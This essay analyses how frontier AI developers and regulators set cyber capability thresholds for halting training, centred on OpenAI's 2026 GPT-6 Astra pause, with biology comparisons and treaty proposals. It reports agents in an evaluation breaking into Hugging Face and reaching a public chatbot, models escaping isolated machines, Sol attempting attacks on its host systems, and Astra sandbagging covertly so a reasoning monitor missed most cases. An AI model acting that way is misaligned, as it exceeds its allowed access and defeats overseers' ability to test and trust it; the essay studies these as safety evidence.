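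Only the High threshold for biology specifies a baseline. The High threshold for cyber refers to "existing bottlenecks", which assumes some knowledge of what holds attackers back, but it specifies no control group or date. At the Critical level, the wording about enabling an expert still implies some comparison, since a model does not enable someone to do what they could do without it. The rest of the Critical wording describes what a model can do, so OpenAI can apply the halt clause for cyber without an uplift trial.

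Using cyber capability as the trigger for halting training is a sensible way to avoid much of the difficulty of measuring uplift. People debate uplift once, when they choose which capabilities to worry about, and then test for those capabilities. This works best for extreme capabilities. Very few people could find and exploit zero-days across many hardened systems, so the choice of control group would hardly affect the measured uplift. For a milder capability, such as breaking into a poorly protected company, that choice could change the result completely.

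The wording leaves other terms open to dispute, though, because OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened". The halt also has no minimum length. It ends when OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and no outsider has to agree that they are adequate.

### Other companies and California

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because this wording is comparative, anyone applying it has to estimate uplift, at least roughly.

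Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 combines the two approaches. It describes specific outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and calls for development to stop if a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The word "uniquely" makes this condition very hard to meet, because Meta could argue that its model does not qualify if a rival's model could produce the same outcome.

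Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a formal threshold for biological weapons but none for cyber, which the company was still investigating. The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

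California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, covers the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That financial threshold is well under a hundredth of OpenAI's. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks, but it does not require them to halt training.

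SB 53 also makes an exception for information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general AI model that underlies chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot, so earlier AI models do not raise the baseline. The exception matters more in biology, where a model helps mainly by providing information. An agent that breaks into a network does more than that, so the exception would not cover the break-in even if a public hacking manual described similar methods.

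### The Astra case

OpenAI's halt clause for cyber became relevant in August 2026, during the development of GPT-6 Astra:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
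| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical in cyber |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after reaching its conclusion. It tightened isolation and network access and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent before establishing that Astra was over the threshold. Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk.

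According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week halt applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

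By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working exploits. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two zero-days during the test.

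Experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra, which could use up to 64 helper agents, took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

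The security company Irregular independently tested Astra on FrontierCyber, Irregular's own set of challenges on real products. Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for Sol. It solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the seven in the top "Elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra avoided detection about as often as Sol, 52% of the time compared with 51%.

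Neither OpenAI's posts nor the cyber section of the system card reports a human uplift trial. They compare Astra with Sol, not with people who have no AI. OpenAI does assess uplift in three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each one, it considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. OpenAI made these judgements without waiting for a trial to confirm them.

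OpenAI justified continuing mainly with evidence about safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also has other layers of protection for requests that the model fails to refuse. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that not failing such tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

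### How far the Astra precedent goes

OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Under its framework, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Irregular contributed test results but had no power to start or end the halt.

Someone else could have concluded from the same results that Astra did not meet the threshold. The threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating-system kernel. The automated tests and Irregular's results also support the higher rating, but Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets counts against it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had already described Sol as having "clear limitations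 against hardened targets", and OpenAI rated Sol only High. Putting Astra in a higher category was reasonable given what it did to the browser and the operating system, but the wording of the threshold did not require it.

The halt clause describes a model that is Critical while OpenAI considers its safeguards inadequate. Astra was never officially in that situation, because OpenAI announced the Critical designation together with its view that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days before the designation. The company had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

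A security incident makes the cause of the pause hard to establish. In July, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. In a post on 18 August, OpenAI gave both this incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In a post on 1 September, it said that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the incident or the evidence about Astra would have been enough on its own to cause the pause.

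The Astra case is nonetheless good evidence that a company can slow training over cyber without first proving uplift. The company's reasons were a demonstrated capability and observed harm. The case is weaker evidence that a capability threshold would be enough by itself, especially for a company that hasn't recently had an embarrassing break-in.

Later events have not made this much clearer. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, cites TechCrunch as linking that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that models now need a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before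 release. These steps depend on whether OpenAI can contain and monitor a model and do not require anyone to show how much it would help a criminal.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the meaning of "hardened"

In November, OpenAI gave its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same Critical rating. CNA notes that the previous one, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High. GPT-6 Cyber produced hundreds of Linux exploits, which supports the higher rating because Linux is widely used in critical systems.

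GPT-6 Cyber's results on Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges are less impressive. Atom Heart Magazine, an Italian publication, reports from the model's system card that it solved 90 of the 288 challenges and none of the 15 hardest, and that it failed against fully hardened targets. Astra, a general model, solved 96, slightly more than the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48% and Astra 42%. GPT-6 Cyber scored 37% on a hardened version of that test.

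These results do not prove that OpenAI applied its threshold wrongly, because a system can be hardened without being fully hardened, and the threshold requires exploits in many systems, not all. But two groups of experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the threshold required a halt. A company's leadership can settle that disagreement internally, but rival companies or governments would need to agree on a list of systems, or at least on a way to choose them.

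### Precaution in biology

Companies have also applied biological thresholds without proof of uplift, even though OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires a comparison with the tools of 2021. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In its August 2026 post on Astra, OpenAI presents the cyber measures as an application of the same principle.

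OpenAI still relies on precaution for biology. For Astra, it used four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared the scores with thresholds based on how well experts do. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious upper estimate that counts those refusals as correct answers:

| Questions about | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
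|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI concluded it should treat the model as High "precautionarily", and added that further wet-lab uplift studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI can therefore start precautions without a laboratory trial, though a trial can later give it a reason to relax them. This is sensible when a trial takes months and safeguards take effect immediately.

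The biological cases involved safeguards, which are much less disruptive than halting training. If OpenAI has overestimated the biological risk, some legitimate researchers get unnecessary refusals. Astra did not reach the Critical level in biology because it stayed below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. The precautions in biology show that companies will accept moderate disruption on uncertain evidence, and the Astra pause suggests that at least one will accept greater disruption for a few weeks.

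### The case against a cyber trigger

Critics of cyber triggers can fairly say that any interested party can dispute the baseline. A developer can point to free hacking tools, a competitor's model or a skilled criminal group and deny that its own model adds anything. Fixing a date for the baseline rules out some of these excuses, and a capability threshold avoids repeating the comparison for every model, but neither removes the incentive to dispute the result. A developer that can't argue about the control group may instead argue about whether the target was hardened. It is easy to imagine such a dispute over the results for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. This would still be an improvement, because independent testers can inspect a target's protections, while no one can observe what thousands of criminals would have done without AI.

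A more serious problem with this trigger may be that defenders use the same skill. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber and other models attack its own systems, where the models escaped from isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they found. The security company Dragos reports that an OpenAI model working on a mock power plant found two zero-days in software for managing power equipment. If OpenAI had stopped developing such models earlier, those flaws might still be unknown to the people who can fix them, and an attacker might find them first.

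Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds. ITPro quotes Linus Torvalds as saying in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But it also cites Google figures showing that the number of newly disclosed flaws per month had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number of flaws attackers exploited was rising similarly. A hospital running old equipment also lacks the many active maintainers that Linux has.

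The benefit to defenders is a good argument against a permanent ban on cyber capability, but a weaker one against a temporary halt, because defenders can keep using existing models while a developer secures the next one. OpenAI has also given approved security professionals access to capabilities that it withholds from the public. A halt would still harm defenders if the next model would find flaws that current ones miss, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. Whoever designs a trigger should account for that harm, which is much smaller for a halt of a few weeks than for one of several years.

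Another problem is that models cross cyber capability thresholds frequently. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical seven months later. By then it had retired two of its tests for High capability because models scored too well for the results to be useful.

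A threshold that requires safeguards has not failed when a model crosses it, since its purpose is to have the safeguards ready. A trigger for halting training must also separate the models above that threshold by how capable they are. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so once Astra had crossed that level and the company had judged the safeguards adequate, the wording did not distinguish a slightly better model from one that could disable a country's power supply. A usable trigger would need further levels, each with its own requirements. Developers should also set those levels before they know how the next model performs, because a company that rewrites its threshold after seeing the results can avoid almost any halt.

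The last common objection is that most cyberattacks are not catastrophes. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $20.9 billion, about a tenth of the lowest amount that could count as the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even a large rise in ordinary fraud and ransomware would fall short of that threshold. A single bad pandemic could easily exceed it, so a halt seems easier to justify in biology.

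This is a strong reason not to halt training over AI's ability to improve phishing emails. It applies less to a model that can attack many hardened systems at once, since such an attack could do far more damage than ordinary cybercrime. The evidence for such a catastrophe is thin because none has happened, but the same is true of a large AI-assisted biological attack. Anyone who rejects a cyber trigger because the worst case is unprecedented needs a reason to accept one for biology. One reasonable basis for the distinction is that we know from past pandemics how many people a disease can kill, while nobody knows whether a cyberattack could kill thousands.

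A trigger based on capability tests can also halt training too late, because a model might deliberately do worse on a test than it could, a behaviour called sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it sandbags by choice. But a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than a low score from an older one. A high score is as convincing as before, because testers can check whether the model actually broke into a computer.

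### What an agreement between states would need

A company that halts alone may lose ground to its competitors, so several proposals would have many developers or countries stop under the same conditions. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes rules of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if necessary. He calls such capabilities tripwires, and one of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. These rules can apply once a model has the capability, without proof that anyone has misused it.

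In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. The line for weapons of mass destruction is comparative, because it forbids AI systems that substantially increase people's ability to design them. The cyber line forbids systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. OpenAI drew the same distinction between the two fields a year later. The scientists' cyber line is considerably lower than OpenAI's Critical threshold, since an automated theft from one poorly defended bank could cause serious losses. Strict enforcement by governments would probably have prohibited some agents that companies already sell.

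To turn such a line into a treaty, governments would have to agree on a test. They might let an independent body secretly choose 20 hardened systems and require a halt if a model breaks into at least four. If attempts on different systems are independent, a model with a 10% chance against each one would trigger a halt about 13% of the time, and a model with a 40% chance about 98% of the time. Governments could raise the limit if they feared needless halts more, or lower it if they feared missed dangers more. They couldn't calculate these error rates if the treaty used a phrase like "many hardened systems" instead.

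The test's difficulty would be hard to keep constant from year to year. Testers who find a zero-day in a real product normally report it, and the developer fixes it. If the independent body kept the unpatched version for future tests, the flaw might become public and end up in later models' training data, as OpenAI suspects happened with ExploitBench. If it used the patched version, the test would become harder. The body would probably have to replace its targets regularly and use older models to check that the difficulty had not changed much.

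If the treaty used uplift at any point, governments would need to agree on a fixed baseline date, so that no country could excuse its newest model by pointing to another country's model. The choice of date would be partly political, because an earlier date makes the newest model's uplift look larger.

The treaty would also have to assign the burden of proof. OpenAI's handling of biology suggests a practical arrangement in which a capability test is enough to start a halt. The developer could then end the halt by showing that its safeguards work or by running a trial large enough to rule out any important uplift. Uncertainty about uplift would prolong the halt instead of preventing it. Developers would have good reason to pay for better trials, but also to design trials that are unlikely to detect uplift, so someone else should choose the tasks and the control group.

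OpenAI's latest proposal puts the burden on developers in a similar way. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its leaders ask for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The proposal does not name a cyber threshold. It bases the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

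perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that came next, and n is the number of predictions. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

Measuring perplexity avoids every argument about hacking tools and control groups, but perplexity has no direct link to harm. Extra security training like GPT-6 Cyber's could make a model much better at attacking computers while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. InfoCom reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

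OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other AI systems can detect dangerous behaviour in a model. Such a condition might stop a developer, since OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. It suits the risk of a model attacking computers without being asked, as happened to Hugging Face, but does little about a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody monitors it.

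OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. A few hours earlier, according to InfoCom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. Anthropic has also said that it delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Both companies have therefore slowed down without a treaty, but neither can confirm what the other has done. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

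Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and a clear definition of training. During OpenAI's August pause, some reinforcement learning stopped while smaller runs and safety work continued. A treaty that banned only very large runs would have allowed much of this activity. A ban on all training would have stopped the work on safeguards that was supposed to end the halt, and it would be harder to enforce because small runs are easier to hide.

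Governments may be less willing to accept inspection in cyber than in biology. Most have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, so they could accept limits on AI that helps make such weapons without giving up anything they openly claim to want. No comparable treaty bans hacking by states, and several governments keep zero-days for their own use. These governments might sign an agreement that restrains their rivals' models but then resist a test that could reveal how capable their own models are at hacking.
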